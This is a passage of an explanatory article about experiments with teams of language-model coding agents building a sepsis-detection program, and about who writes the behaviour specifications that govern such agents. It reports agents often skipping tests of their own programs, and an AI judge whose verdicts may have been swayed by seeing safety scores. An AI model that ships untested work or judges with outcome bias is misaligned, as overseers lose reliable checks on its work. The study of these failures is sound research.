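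In one of the unsuccessful arrangements, the researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw. People who campaign to change a profession's norms send roughly the same message. It didn't close the gap on the sepsis task, and neither did asking agents to review one another's work for safety. Giving one agent both the duty and the authority worked much better. The fairness specialists whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had the duty but rarely the authority.

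This result comes from language models, so it can't show that shared responsibility fails in human teams. The explanation for it is also uncertain. Another Claude model read the transcripts to judge whether agents had tested the program. Its input included how safe the result was, which could have influenced its judgement despite an instruction to quote evidence. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The safety score also rewards caution regardless of its drawbacks, so a program that treated every patient would get a perfect score.

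### Who would write the norms for agents?

If a written instruction can change how agents work, it could spread a practice much faster than teaching could. Srinivasan and colleagues built software that describes a team of agents in a single file. A company that sells such software could add a safety lead to every team by default, and its customers would have one after the next update. A degree course might take 5 to 15 years to have a comparable effect.

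Developers could also train a model to follow a specification. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this with the long documents they publish on how their models should behave. A change to one of these documents could affect millions of users within months. But agents may not follow a document, and in the sepsis task the document alone did not make them test more often. Someone would have to measure whether agents' behaviour had changed, as with engineers who have taken a course.

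A mistake would spread just as fast. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each rely on their own engineers, and the engineers at 5% of the hospitals misunderstand how to test a medical program. Then 50 hospitals have a badly tested program. If all 1,000 hospitals instead use agents that follow the same faulty instruction, all of them have one. But one correction would fix all 1,000, while fixing the 50 would require finding and retraining the engineers at each hospital.

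Specifications would also leave the choice of norms to fewer people. Thousands of people can argue about a norm, adapt it or refuse to follow it as it spreads through a profession, but when a company writes the norm into a model, a small group of employees decides, and customers can adjust the result only within limits the company sets. In a third set of tasks, in which agents wrote proposals for consulting clients, Srinivasan and colleagues used Anthropic's own document to choose the ethical standards for scoring Anthropic's models. That makes sense for checking whether the models behave as the company intended, but it can't show whether that behavior is right.

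Outsiders could have more say. Governments could require companies to publish these specifications and explain any changes, as California does with safety frameworks. A medical regulator could write the testing rules for agents that build hospital software. Neither measure would bind someone who downloads an open model and removes its instructions.

Ordinary practitioners would still have to supply information that a general specification can't. Anthropic doesn't know how many missed sepsis cases a particular hospital would accept to save money, and an agent wouldn't know unless somebody told it. Nobody could have met both targets in the experiment, so the most useful response might have been to say so and ask which one mattered more. The researchers scored only the finished programs, so their results don't show how often an agent did that. An engineer given the same two targets by a manager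 would also need to raise the conflict, and the manager would need to be willing to listen.
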